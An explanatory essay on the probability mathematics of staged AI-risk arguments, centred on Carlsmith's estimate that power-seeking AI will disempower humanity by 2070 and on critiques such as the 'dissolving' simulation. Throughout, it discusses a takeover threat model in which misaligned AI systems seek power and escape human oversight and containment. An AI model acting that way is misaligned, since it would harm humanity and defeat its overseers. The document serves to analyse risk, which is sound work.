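# Can branch weights in multi-step AI risk arguments be read as probabilities?

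## What is a staged AI-risk argument, and when are its numbers probabilities?

In a staged AI-risk argument, the author splits the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe into several smaller claims, called stages or premises. The author then puts a number on each and multiplies the numbers to get a figure for the whole claim. Each number is a credence, which is a person's degree of belief in a claim on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), usually written as a percentage.

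A much-discussed example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), which Joseph Carlsmith wrote while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He estimates how likely it is that humanity will permanently lose control of its future to power-seeking AI systems by 2070. In his scenario, people build AI systems that make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, but the objectives turn out to differ from what the builders wanted. The systems seek power because it is useful for almost any objective.

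The argument is still in use. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) takes it as a leading statement of the worry, in order to dispute it. The table below uses his short names for the premises. He works from a shorter text, which *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (Carlsmith, 2023) announced for a collection Thorstad helped to edit. The numbers come from the original report.

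| Premise | What it claims about the years up to 2070 | Credence, given all the premises above | Running product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Possibility | It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, that plan, and that understand what power would do for them | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build and use such systems | 80% | 52% |
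| Alignment Difficulty | It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Power-Seeking | Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
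| Catastrophe | That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning roughly that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

The support for these numbers varies a good deal. The 65% on Possibility comes from Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, which he doesn't defend in the report, and he invites readers to substitute their own. He doubts Incentives mostly because collections of narrow, specialised programs might do the work without anything that plans. On Alignment Difficulty, he expects it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power on any input, but he finds it much less clear how hard it is to build one that avoids doing so on the inputs it will actually receive. He puts Disempowerment at only 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still far short of the end of human control. He admits that he hasn't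 thought very much about the 95% on Catastrophe.

Carlsmith reports the product as about 5% and calls it unstable. His low-end guesses for the premises give about 0.1%, and his high-end guesses give about 40%. His central estimate itself varies between 1% and 10% with his mood and the considerations he has in mind. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. He gave only the new total, so readers can't tell which premises he had revised. In late 2025 he wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that AI technology has a "double-digit" probability of destroying the future of the human species. This figure isn't directly comparable to the earlier ones because it has no 2070 deadline or breakdown into premises, and its wording is not limited to power-seeking.

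Carlsmith doesn't think he worded the premises behind his original numbers precisely enough to forecast them the way traders on a prediction market forecast an election. He gives numbers anyway because he thinks a phrase like "significant risk" is worse. With numbers, people can at least find out where they disagree. One person can interpret each premise consistently while working through the list, but two people arguing over a premise may interpret it differently.

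The product is also a lower bound, even for this one kind of catastrophe, because the catastrophe could happen even if a premise is false. Someone might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, or deploy one by accident, though it never looked attractive. Systems that don't meet the definition in Possibility might still seek power. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two to cover such cases. He also mentions the objection that multiplying many stages pushes the answer down by itself, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named the multiple-stage fallacy.

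### The rules

In mathematics the word "probability" has a fixed meaning, which Andrei Kolmogorov laid down in 1933 in a short set of axioms. Write P(A) for the number that someone attaches to a claim A. For an argument with finitely many stages, the axioms come to this:

- P(A) is never below 0.
- If A is certain to be true, P(A) = 1.
- If A and B cannot both be true, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

The last rule is additivity, and most of the familiar facts about probability follow from it. Exactly one of a claim and its denial is true, so P(A) + P(not A) = 1. And if B is true in every case where A is true, and perhaps in others, then P(A) can't be larger than P(B).

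A conditional probability, written P(B | A), is the probability of B given that A is true. The definition is

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A), as long as P(A) is above 0.

Multiply both sides by P(A) and the result is P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A). Now treat "A and B" as a single claim and do the same with a third claim C:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B).

This is the chain rule, and with six claims it has six factors, exactly as in Carlsmith's multiplication. The chain rule is a theorem, and it doesn't assume that the premises are independent, because the conditional probabilities already account for any dependence.

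A set of numbers that breaks none of these rules is coherent. Carlsmith's six credences are coherent, but any six numbers between 0 and 1 would be too. Given a million possible worlds, one could mark 65% of them as worlds where Possibility holds, mark 80% of those as worlds where Incentives also holds, and continue down the table. This would work with any percentages. Incoherence becomes possible only when the same person commits to another number that the first six already fix or limit.

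(There is a way to go wrong even with six. All the factors in the chain rule have to belong to one and the same P. If Carlsmith's numbers move with his mood, and he settled on Alignment Difficulty on a gloomy day and Disempowerment on a cheerful one, the product is a perfectly good probability that was never anybody's credence.)

Carlsmith does commit to further numbers in an appendix to the report, where he runs the argument again with three premises. He keeps Possibility at 65% and gives Alignment Difficulty 35%, conditional on Possibility alone. He gives the last premise, that deployed systems disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale, 20% conditional on the other two. Alignment Difficulty drops from 40% because it is no longer conditional on strong incentives, and Carlsmith thinks that without those incentives fewer dangerous systems would look attractive enough to deploy.

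Do the 40% and the 35% fit together? Additivity gives a way to check. Within the worlds where Possibility holds, Carlsmith gives strong incentives 80% and weak ones 20%, so

0.35 = 0.80 × 0.40 + 0.20 × x,

where x is his credence in Alignment Difficulty if incentives are weak. That makes x = 0.15. He never states this number, but he has committed himself to it, and it is a sensible one: it lies between 0 and 1, and it is lower than 40%, as his explanation requires.

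The totals are less consistent. If all six premises hold, the three-premise story is also true, so the three-premise total must be at least as high as the six-premise total. But 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20 is 4.6%, and the six premises give 5.1%. This is strictly incoherent, but it matters little, since all his numbers are multiples of 5% and changing the 20% to 23% would remove the discrepancy. The comparison still shows how to test coherence, which requires two ways of calculating the same quantity.

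Another test of the same kind counted more heavily against the 5% estimate. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith (2023) explains why he came to think 5% was too low. If the total risk is 5% and Possibility accounts for a factor of 65%, the risk once such systems are possible is about 8%. So in 2021 he was in effect predicting that he would look at machines better than humans at science, strategy and persuasion and feel 92% sure that things would be fine. When he thought about it, he expected to be much more frightened than that.

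The rules can reveal this kind of conflict, but they don't determine which number should change. Carlsmith considers someone with a phobia of flying who knows that her estimate of the chance of a crash will jump once she is on the plane. She shouldn't raise her estimate today for that reason. Carlsmith raised his own estimate because he trusts his better-informed future self more than his present self about AI. Someone who suspected that their future fear of AI would be a phobia could keep the 8% and be just as coherent.

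### What is wrong with breaking them

The standard argument for coherence, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti in the 1920s and 1930s, treats a credence as a betting price. Someone whose credence in a claim is 30% regards $30 as fair for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true, and will buy or sell at that price.

Suppose Ann's credence in A is 50%, her credence in B given A is 40%, and her credence in "A and B" is 30%. By the chain rule, the last number should be 20%. A bookmaker can offer her three trades, each fair by her own prices. The table shows what she gains or loses in dollars.

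| Trade | A false | A true, B false | Both true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann buys, for $30, a ticket that pays $100 if A and B are both true | −30 | −30 | +70 |
| Ann sells, for $40, a ticket that pays $100 if B is true; if A is false the sale is off and she returns the money | 0 | +40 | −60 |
| Ann sells, for $20, a ticket that pays $40 if A is true | +20 | −20 | −20 |
| Total | −10 | −10 | −10 |

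She loses $10 whatever happens, which is the gap between 30% and 20% on a $100 ticket. If her credences obeyed the rules of probability, no set of trades at her own prices could guarantee her a loss.

The bookmaker only exposes Ann's mistake, which is that she has put two prices on the same thing. The ticket on "A and B" is worth $30 to her if she buys it whole and $20 if she puts it together from parts. Her prices are inconsistent even if she declines to bet, and even though nobody will be around to collect on a bet about human extinction. A foundation that sets its budget by numbers like hers will spend 50% more on the same risk if its staff happen to estimate the conclusion directly instead of stage by stage.

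Carlsmith's 2023 essay has a variant in which the clashing credences are held at different times. Someone thinks that catastrophe has a 20% chance if the next big AI model turns out to be alarmingly clever. She therefore agrees that, if it does, she will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 if catastrophe happens. When the model turns out to be alarmingly clever, her credence jumps to 50%, so she is selling for $30 a ticket she now values at $50. Unlike Ann, she isn't certain to lose money, since the catastrophe may never come. But the conditional credence she stated beforehand didn't match her credence once the condition came true, and Carlsmith found the same problem with his own 8%.

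Coherence is a low standard. Someone could give every premise in the table 1%, or every premise 99%, and be coherent but badly wrong about the world. Coherence still matters because an incoherent set of numbers doesn't amount to a single view that could be right or wrong.

### Event trees and logic trees

*AI probability trees*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draws Carlsmith's argument as an interactive tree with a fork for each premise, and includes a warning that he no longer fully endorses the numbers. Such a tree is called an event tree, a diagram whose branches are things that may happen, one after another. The number on a branch, its branch weight, is the chance that events go that way once they have reached the fork.

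Scientists who study earthquakes and volcanoes also use logic trees, which look almost the same but have a different meaning. The branches of a logic tree are rival models, or rival values for some quantity. The University of South Florida's *Forecasting lava flows with a logic tree* illustrates the method with the danger of lava reaching Flagstaff, Arizona. A forecast needs models of where a new volcanic vent will open, how often vents form, and how lava spreads from a vent, and there are competing candidates for each. The forecasters give every candidate a weight, so that the weights at each fork sum to 1. They then multiply the probability that each model yields by the model's weight, and add up the results.

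The branches at a fork in a logic tree are alternative models of the same thing, such as where volcanic vents open near Flagstaff, and each branch's weight is a degree of trust in that model. The fork doesn't represent an event, such as a vent opening, which anyone could observe by waiting. Specialists call chance variation in the world aleatory uncertainty and lack of knowledge about the world epistemic uncertainty. Logic trees are for the epistemic kind.

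Both sorts of weight may be subjective expert judgments, but they are judgments about different things. "Lava will reach the city" is true or false, so a credence in it can obey Kolmogorov's axioms. The 0.6 in "I trust this model at 0.6" can obey them too if it means the probability that the model is true. But it might equally mean that the model is the most convenient one available, or that it should have 60% of the influence on the result, and there are no axioms for those judgments. *Logic-trees*, in the manual of OpenQuake, a program for calculating earthquake hazard, allows either reading by describing the number on a branch as "a degree of confidence or a probability".

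Carlsmith's argument is therefore an event tree, though two of its stages fit that form imperfectly. Alignment Difficulty is closer to a standing fact about engineering than to an event, and Catastrophe is partly a moral question. Thorstad points out that a philosopher might deny that the outcome is a catastrophe by arguing that humanity's artificial successors could be wiser and more numerous than we are, and nothing that happens before 2070 would prove that philosopher wrong.

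More important, a second tree is implicit in the numbers. Carlsmith notes that humans have a much better chance of containing AI failures if capabilities grow gradually, because they can learn from each failure and have time to respond. They have much less time if AI takes over the work of improving AI and capabilities grow rapidly. He calls it a very open question which of these will happen. His 40% on Disempowerment must therefore blend a lower number for a gradual world with a higher number for a rapid one, but he doesn't give the breakdown. Here is a possible one, with the event tree cut down to two premises. The 0.65 and the 0.40 are Carlsmith's; everything in the logic tree is invented.

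```
EVENT TREE
(in a world where Possibility, Incentives and
Alignment Difficulty already hold)

Power-Seeking?
|-- yes 0.65 -- Disempowerment?
|               |-- yes 0.40     0.65 x 0.40 = 0.26
|               `-- no  0.60     0.65 x 0.60 = 0.39
`-- no  0.35                                   0.35

LOGIC TREE
(for the single number 0.40 above)

How do AI capabilities grow?
|-- gradually, weight 0.75     Disempowerment: 0.30
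`-- rapidly,   weight 0.25     Disempowerment: 0.70

0.75 x 0.30 + 0.25 x 0.70 = 0.40
```

The three paths through the event tree are possible sequences of events, and their chances sum to 1. The 0.40 in the middle is a weighted average of the chance of disempowerment under two pictures of AI development, and the chance is not 40% under either one. This average is a probability only if the weights, 0.75 and 0.25, are probabilities, which requires that exactly one of the pictures is true.

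The folding also hides disagreements. Suppose Ben puts Disempowerment at 40% regardless of how fast AI progresses. He and the owner of the logic tree above would write the same figure in the same box. But if they learned that capabilities were growing rapidly, the tree's owner would move to 70% and Ben would stay at 40%.

(The example assumes that the 0.65 on Power-Seeking is the same on both pictures. If it weren't, reaching the Disempowerment fork would itself be evidence for one picture over the other, and the weights there would no longer be 0.75 and 0.25.)

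Carlsmith's numbers also seem to include a discount for doubts about the framework itself. He has a background sense that visions of the future this specific tend to be wrong, and he knows that his friends and colleagues are already worried about AI. He writes that he tried "to hazily incorporate" such doubts into the probabilities. This is reasonable, but it means that a premise's number reflects both his view of the premise and, by some unknown amount, his trust in the way of thinking that produced the list.

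### Three conditions

For the product of a staged argument to be the probability of its outcome, each number must be conditional on the earlier stages. Carlsmith writes this condition into every premise after Possibility. Thorstad removes the conditions when he restates the argument, and says so. This doesn't harm his paper, because he is disputing the case for Alignment Difficulty and Power-Seeking and doesn't need to multiply anything. But multiplying the unconditional credences would give a result that is far too low. If later premises can hold only when the earlier ones do, Carlsmith's unconditional credence in each premise is the running product in the table: 65%, 52%, 20.8% and so on down to 5.1%. The product of those six numbers is below 0.003%, because it counts the doubt about Possibility six times. A milder version of this mistake, which is harder to spot and which Carlsmith lists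 as a danger, is to write "given the earlier premises" but fail to imagine a world in which they have all come true.

The branches at each fork must also be exclusive and exhaustive, which means that exactly one of them is true. The event tree meets this condition automatically, since a premise either holds or it doesn't. But anyone who reads the 5% as the whole risk of this kind of catastrophe is also assuming that every "no" branch leads to safety. The condition is harder to meet in a logic tree. OpenQuake's manual describes exclusivity as fairly easy to accept and exhaustiveness as much harder, because a complete list of the possible models presupposes knowledge that nobody can take for granted. Weights that sum to 1 are no evidence that the list is complete, since dividing any set of weights by their total makes them sum to 1.

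Finally, each number must refer to a definite event, one that an observer in 2070 could say had or hadn't happened. The trillion dollars of damage in Power-Seeking comes closest, while "strong incentives", "much harder" and "superficially attractive" are far less definite. Carlsmith is reluctant to tighten them because a very exact premise can exclude scenarios that ought to count. But vagueness can also make the multiplication invalid. The chain rule multiplies P(A) by P(B | A), and A has to be the same claim in both places. Thorstad observes that an AI system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned on the usual definitions, but that only a much more drastic kind of misalignment would make a system disempower anyone. Suppose a reader gives a high number to "AI systems will be misaligned" with the green tea in mind, and then a high number to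 "misaligned systems will seize power" with the drastic kind in mind. The product of those numbers is not the probability of anything, even if each is a sound credence in its own claim.

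## How does dependence between stages change the product?

Two stages are independent if learning that one has happened leaves the probability of the other unchanged, so that P(B | A) = P(B). The chain rule works whether or not the stages are independent, as long as each probability is conditional on the earlier stages. Using P(B) in place of P(B | A) can make the product wrong by a factor of five or more, even if P(A) and P(B) are both correct.

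### A hard world and an easy world

In an invented example, the world is either "hard" or "easy", with equal chance, and nobody knows which. Four stages lead to catastrophe. Each stage happens with probability 0.9 in a hard world and 0.1 in an easy world. Within either kind of world, the stages are independent.

Taken by itself, each stage has probability

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5,

and someone who multiplies four of these gets 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. But the probability that all four happen is

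0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.1⁴ = 0.32805 + 0.00005 = 32.8%.

The chain rule gives the same answer once the numbers are conditional. Suppose the first stage has happened. That was nine times as likely in a hard world as in an easy one, so the chance that the world is hard goes up from 50% to 90%. The second stage then has probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Each further stage makes a hard world more nearly certain:

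| Stage | Chance that the world is hard, given all earlier stages | Probability of the stage, given all earlier stages | Running product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 50% |
| 2 | 90% | 0.82 | 41% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 0.89 | 36.5% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 0.90 | 32.8% |

In this example, the first stage changes the probability of the second only by giving evidence about what kind of world this is. No stage causes the next. A hidden fact like this, which raises or lowers the chance of several stages at once, is a common cause. The naive product gets worse as the common cause affects more stages, because each extra stage halves the naive figure but takes only about a tenth off the correct one. With six stages, the naive answer is 1.6% and the correct one is 26.6%.

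Poor international coordination is one candidate for a common cause in Carlsmith's argument. He expects high-impact power-seeking partly because he is pessimistic about governments' ability to coordinate. If they coordinate badly, they will be worse at keeping dangerous systems out of use and at recovering control afterwards, so Power-Seeking and Disempowerment both become more likely.

Carlsmith did write every premise as conditional, and he seems to have estimated them that way, since he says that conditioning on strong incentives and difficult alignment raises his probability for Power-Seeking "a lot". (His numbers don't climb steadily like those in the table, but that doesn't prove he failed to condition, because his stages are not equally demanding to begin with.) Still, anyone who doesn't really imagine the earlier premises as true, a mistake Carlsmith lists, will treat the premises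 as less correlated than they are. The forum post *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* raises the same worry about another staged argument, that people can think they are conditioning on the earlier stages when they aren't. A later section discusses whether people can condition properly, which has to be tested by experiment.

A philosophical exchange shows how an unconditional probability can be mislabeled as a conditional one. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) list four ways humanity might survive AI. Science might hit a barrier before AI becomes extremely powerful, humanity might ban the research, powerful systems might have goals that keep them from destroying us, or people might reliably detect and disable any that lack such goals. Doom requires all four to fail, so its probability is the product of each one's probability of failing given that the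 earlier ones failed. Someone with no idea how likely these failures are might set each of those probabilities at 50% and get a 6.25% chance of doom.

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, a commentary on an earlier version of that paper, thinks this is too low even for someone who knows nothing. The best way to oversee powerful AI may be to use other AI, which works only if that AI is aligned. Suppose oversight in general has a 50% chance of success, and half of that chance comes from methods that rely on aligned AI. If alignment has already failed, those methods are gone and 25% is left. Oversight now fails with probability 75%, and the total becomes

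0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.4%.

A ban on research is also a crude kind of oversight, and it too has failed by this point. If each of the three kinds of method (aligned AI, bans, everything else) accounts for a third of the 50%, only the last third remains, and the total rises to 10.4%.

The exact figures are uncertain because they depend on how many kinds of oversight one lists, and they assume that the remaining methods work as well when alignment has failed as when it hasn't. Grossi also concedes that the underlying principle, which gives equal probability to options one can't tell apart, is controversial. If the original 50% really was conditional on the failure of alignment, it needs no correction. But someone who chooses 50% out of ignorance is probably thinking about oversight in general, with all its methods still available, and in that case the correction is in the right direction.

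### What the separate probabilities leave open

If an author gives only the separate probabilities of two stages, 0.8 and 0.7, and doesn't say how the stages are related, the probability that both happen can be anything from 0.5 to 0.7. It is 0.56 if they are independent. Suppose there are 100 equally likely worlds, and the first stage fails in 20 and the second in 30. If the two never fail in the same world, 50 worlds have a failure and both stages happen in the other 50. If the first stage fails only in worlds where the second also fails, both happen in 70.

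In general, for two stages with probabilities a and b, the conjunction lies between

max(0, a + b − 1) and min(a, b).

George Boole had the idea in 1854, and Maurice Fréchet derived the inequalities explicitly in 1935. With more stages, the upper limit is still the smallest stage probability. For n stages, the lower limit is the sum of their probabilities minus (n − 1), or zero if that is negative. Four stages at 0.5 each can therefore have a joint probability anywhere from 0 to 0.5. In the hard-or-easy example, the separate probabilities are all correct but barely constrain the joint probability.

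When the stages have small probabilities, dependence can raise their joint probability above the independent product by much more than it can lower it. Two stages at 1% each have a joint probability of 0.01% if they are independent, but it could be as high as 1%, a hundred times as much. If each of Carlsmith's premises can hold only when the earlier ones do, his total of 5.1% is the highest joint probability his unconditional credences allow, and the product of those credences is close to the lowest.

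### When an early disaster prevents a later one

Dependence can also make the naive product too high. Suppose the probability of a serious AI accident in the next few years is 0.5. If it happens, frightened governments tighten the rules, and a much larger disaster later on has probability 0.2. If it doesn't, everyone stays complacent and the larger disaster has probability 0.6. The overall probability of the larger disaster is then 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4. Multiplying the overall probabilities of the two events gives 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 for both happening, but the correct figure is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

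This effect contributes to Carlsmith's estimate. He gives Power-Seeking a 35% chance of being false partly because he expects a good number of "warning shots" (smaller failures that alert people to the danger), and the premise holds only if people haven't responded to them adequately. He thinks a frightening enough failure could bring product recalls, regulation, international agreements, and even global bans that would have seemed out of the question before. He points to nuclear power, which countries like the US cut back after well-known accidents.

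At the next premise, Disempowerment, the dependence probably runs both ways. A trillion dollars of damage would provoke a response, which lowers the chance that AI systems go on to disempower everyone. But damage on that scale would also show that the systems are dangerous and that earlier warnings had failed to stop them, which raises the chance. Carlsmith says that things would look dire by then, though the world might still respond effectively. His 40% is the net result of both effects, so we can't tell from it how large either one is.

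The response to a warning may do harm. Grossi argues that nuclear accidents dried up funding for nuclear research, which delayed safer reactors and left older, less safe ones running. A push to ban AI research could have a similar effect. If the ban fails and powerful AI arrives anyway, mostly by improving itself, people will face it with outdated methods of control. A failed attempt at a ban therefore makes oversight more likely to fail. An event tree that branches only on whether a ban succeeds can't show this, because it puts a failed attempt and no attempt on the same branch. The number at the oversight fork then has to be an average over both cases.

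### Uncertain stage numbers

So far each stage has had a single number, but many people would rather give a range because they aren't sure what the number should be. Suppose a forecaster thinks the right number for each of two stages is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. The average for each stage is 0.5, and the product of the averages is 0.25.

If the forecaster's errors on the two stages are independent, there are four equally likely combinations, with products 0.01, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.81. Their average is 0.25, as hoped. But if the errors move together, so that both numbers are low or both are high, the only products are 0.01 and 0.81, and their average is 0.41. If the errors move in opposite directions, the product is always 0.09. The general rule for two uncertain numbers X and Y is

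mean of X × Y = (mean of X) × (mean of Y) + covariance of X and Y,

where the covariance is the average of the product of their deviations from their means. Here each deviation is 0.4 in size, so the covariance is +0.16 when they move together and −0.16 when they move apart. Independent errors have zero covariance, and then the product of the means is correct.

The 0.41 also appears in the table above, as the running product after two stages. The two figures match because being unsure whether the right number for both stages is 0.1 or 0.9 is the same as being unsure whether the world is hard or easy.

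Risk analysts often handle uncertain inputs by simulation. A computer draws a number for each stage from its range, multiplies the numbers, and repeats this thousands of times. If it draws each stage independently, the average result is the product of the average inputs, apart from sampling noise. The simulation also shows the spread of the results, but it can't reveal a correlation that its design leaves out. Carlsmith tried a rough version on his own premises. It slightly narrowed the gap between his lowest and highest totals, and he noted that it failed to capture some correlations.

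### The "dissolving" simulation

In 2022 Alex Bates, a health economist posting as Froolow, ran a much more thorough simulation of Carlsmith's model in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*. Bates borrowed the method from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who had used it on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilisations when rough estimates suggest there should be many.

The inputs came from a survey of 42 people in online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves experts. Respondents estimated the risk once advanced AI exists, with no 2070 deadline, so the survey omitted Carlsmith's first premise. It also added a premise that nobody deliberately gives the AI a task that leads to human extinction, to separate loss of control from misuse. Multiplying the typical answer to each question gave 18.7%. The simulation instead picked one respondent's answer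 at random, separately for each stage, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times.

Just over half of the runs produced a risk below 3%, and about 5% produced a risk of 50% or more. Bates concluded that the risk is more likely than not under 3%, and gave 1.6% as the best single figure.

The spread arises because a single low answer makes the whole product low, and no high answer can offset it, since probabilities stop at 100%. Four stages at 60% and one at 10% make about 1.3%, and a sixth stage at 100% leaves it there. This effect alone doesn't explain the 1.6%, because the plain average of the runs was about 9.6%. Bates got the lower figure by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which means converting each probability p to odds, p / (1 − p), multiplying the n results together, taking the nth root, and converting back to a probability. For 1% and 50%, this gives about 9%, while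 the plain average is 25.5%.

If the runs stand for equally likely worlds we might be in, the 1.6% can't be the probability of catastrophe. The 5% of runs with a risk of at least 50% contribute at least 0.05 × 0.50 = 2.5% all by themselves. The rules of probability require the plain average here, since the probability of catastrophe is the probability of each kind of world times the risk in that world, added up. (Seismologists have a related dispute over whether to report the mean of their hazard estimates or a percentile.)

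The geometric mean of odds is easier to defend as a way of pooling different people's opinions, as Jaime Sevilla argued in the comments on Schukraft (2023), *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. Schukraft listed the essay among the winners of a $25,000 third prize and cautioned that the judges didn't endorse every argument in the winning entries. Zach Stein-Perlman commented that the geometric mean was irrelevant and that the headline figure should have been the plain average, 9.7%. Sevilla replied that the geometric mean of odds does best in practice when people pool forecasts of complex events. He thought the core problem was the assumption of independence between stages, and that the right procedure was to work out each forecaster's own total first and then pool the totals.

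The essay does acknowledge this weakness. It calls the method "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters" and gives an example: if the first advanced AI turns out to be a copy of a human brain, that affects both when it arrives and how easy it is to align. Challenged by readers, Bates checked the survey and found more correlation between people's answers than chance would produce, most of it positive, but judged that the conclusions would survive. Another reader suggested a more direct test, which was to keep each respondent's answers together instead of shuffling them. The results were roughly as follows:

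| How the answers are combined | Plain average of the totals | Geometric mean of the odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each stage from a randomly chosen respondent | 9.6% | 1.6% |
| Each respondent's own answers multiplied together | 17.3% | 2.3% |

The comparison is imperfect because some respondents skipped questions. Bates accepted that shuffling might have cut the result by about half, and thought this tolerable when the uncertainty spans a factor of ten or more. That seems a fair defence of the general picture, but not of the particular figure. If the runs are treated as possible worlds, the table gives 9.6% with shuffling and 17.3% without it. If they are treated as opinions to pool, there is no reason to pool 5,000 imaginary forecasters assembled from the answers of 42 real ones, and pooling the real ones gives 2.3%.

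One commenter used two imaginary forecasters to explain the problem with shuffling answers stage by stage. Aida gives each of the six stages 10%, for a total of one in a million, and Bjorn gives each 99%, for a total of 94%. They in effect represent the easy world and the hard world. Someone who thinks one of them is right, and trusts them equally, should be at about 47%. Shuffling their answers gives an average of (0.545)⁶, or 2.6%, because nearly every run includes at least one of Aida's low numbers. But if the first stage comes true, trust in Bjorn should rise from 50% to about 91%, and his numbers for the later stages should count for more.

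Shuffling would make more sense if people's answers were correlated only because of temperament, with gloomy respondents raising all their estimates and cheerful ones lowering all of theirs. The correlation would then be a bias to remove. The survey can't show whether the correlation comes from temperament or from real differences in how people think the world works.

The low headline figure also depended on a few extreme answers. When Bates dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to around 7%. Low-risk runs were still common, but many of the very lowest had disappeared.

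### What is a probability of a probability?

Ted Sanders, who also commented on the prize announcement, doubted that the Fermi-paradox method carried over to AI catastrophe at all. The average number of alien civilisations differs from the probability that there are none. If a coin toss decides between ten billion civilisations and none, the average is five billion, but there is still a 50% chance of none. For AI catastrophe, the quantity being estimated is already a probability, and Sanders saw no reason to break it into probabilities of probabilities and average them in a way that makes the answer smaller. After rereading the essay, he thought it made more sense as a way to combine survey answers, and he agreed with Sevilla that assuming independence was the greater error.

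His original puzzle remains, though. This catastrophe is a one-time event that AI either will or won't cause, so what could it mean to be 50% sure that the probability is below 3%?

A credence of 10% can be an average of very different risks. It is the average of 9.9% and 10.1%, and also of 1% and 19%. A 10% chance of a 99.1% risk and a 90% chance of a 0.1% risk also average to 10%. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that we live in a world where the catastrophe happens and a 90% chance that we live in one where it doesn't. Anyone with a credence of 10% can use that last split to claim that the risk in our world is very probably zero. So "the risk is probably below 3%" means little until somebody specifies the fact that separates low-risk worlds from high-risk ones.

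Sometimes there is such a fact. If a bag contains a fair coin and a biased one, someone who draws a coin without looking can be unsure of its chance of heads. In a more practical example from Bates, a house has a 50% yearly risk of fire if a certain bad electrician did the wiring and a 1% risk otherwise. An owner who thinks there is about an 18% chance that he did it should put the risk at about 10%, and should also find out who did the wiring, since the two answers call for very different precautions. The spread is useful here because it shows how much the owner could learn.

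Without a coin or an electrician, the spread might describe where further thought would lead. Carlsmith finds it odd to report a 50% credence that one's credence in something is above 90%. He prefers to assign the 50% to the claim that half a year of thinking would take him past 90%. That is a definite future event, so he can have an ordinary credence in it. This credence also limits what he should believe today, because a person who trusts their later judgement should already hold the average of the credences they might reach. His expected fright at advanced AI counted against his original 5% in much the same way.

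The survey behind the 1.6% supports neither reading. A run at 1% differs from a run at 50% only in whose answers the computer drew. Bates found that answers about whether humans could contain a misbehaving AI did most to separate the low runs from the high ones, and recommended that funders study that question first. This usefully shows where the 42 people disagree. Turning it into a distribution over worlds would still require identifying what fact about AI or its overseers makes containment likely in some worlds and unlikely in others, and estimating how probable that fact is.

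## What happens when the stages leave out routes or the routes overlap?

Carlsmith's product is only a lower bound on the risk because it leaves out catastrophes in which a premise fails. We can include these other routes by adding their probabilities to the product, but if two routes can both happen, the sum counts some futures twice and is too high.

Suppose that either of two events would cause a catastrophe, and that their probabilities are 30% and 20%. The risk depends on how often they happen together:

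| How the two events are related | Chance that both happen | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The 20% event happens only when the 30% event does | 20% | 30% |
| They are independent | 6% | 44% |
| They never happen together | 0% | 50% |

The last column follows from the rule of inclusion and exclusion:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

With three routes, one adds the three probabilities, subtracts the three pairwise overlaps, and then adds back the chance that all three happen, because the subtractions have removed those futures altogether. Ten routes already have 45 pairwise overlaps, so it is usually easier to take the routes in order and count each one only where the earlier ones haven't happened:

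P(A or B) = P(A) + P(not A) × P(B | not A).

For the independent events this gives 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.44. Counting them in the other order gives 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30, which is also 0.44. But the 20% event adds 14 percentage points when counted second and 20 when counted first, so when routes overlap, the share of the risk assigned to each depends on the order.

### Routes outside the six premises

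A catastrophe could still happen after a premise has failed, in ways other than the exceptions Carlsmith lists. For example, alignment might take little extra work, but companies that skip even that might still drive the careful ones out of business. Or someone might use a perfectly obedient AI system to set up a permanent dictatorship. Carlsmith leaves the dictatorship out on purpose, since he is estimating the risk from AI systems that seek power themselves. Leaving it out is a problem only if a reader takes his 5% for the whole risk from AI.

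Nate Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, argued that Carlsmith's 5% estimate was much too low. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose staff are known for their pessimism about AI. He gave the premises of Carlsmith's three-premise version 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. He thought his real figure was higher, partly because some catastrophes don't quite satisfy all three premises. His main example was accidental deployment, which Carlsmith also allows for, and he added cases that violate part of a premise in weird and surprising ways.

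In his inline reply, Carlsmith says he doesn't think his premises miss much. He argues that almost any story of AI catastrophe involves a trillion dollars of damage and the disempowerment of humanity, and that the main ones also involve strong incentives and a hard alignment problem. The premises then miss cases where the incentives are weak, or where alignment is easy and people fail at it anyway. He doubts these make up close to half of the risk.

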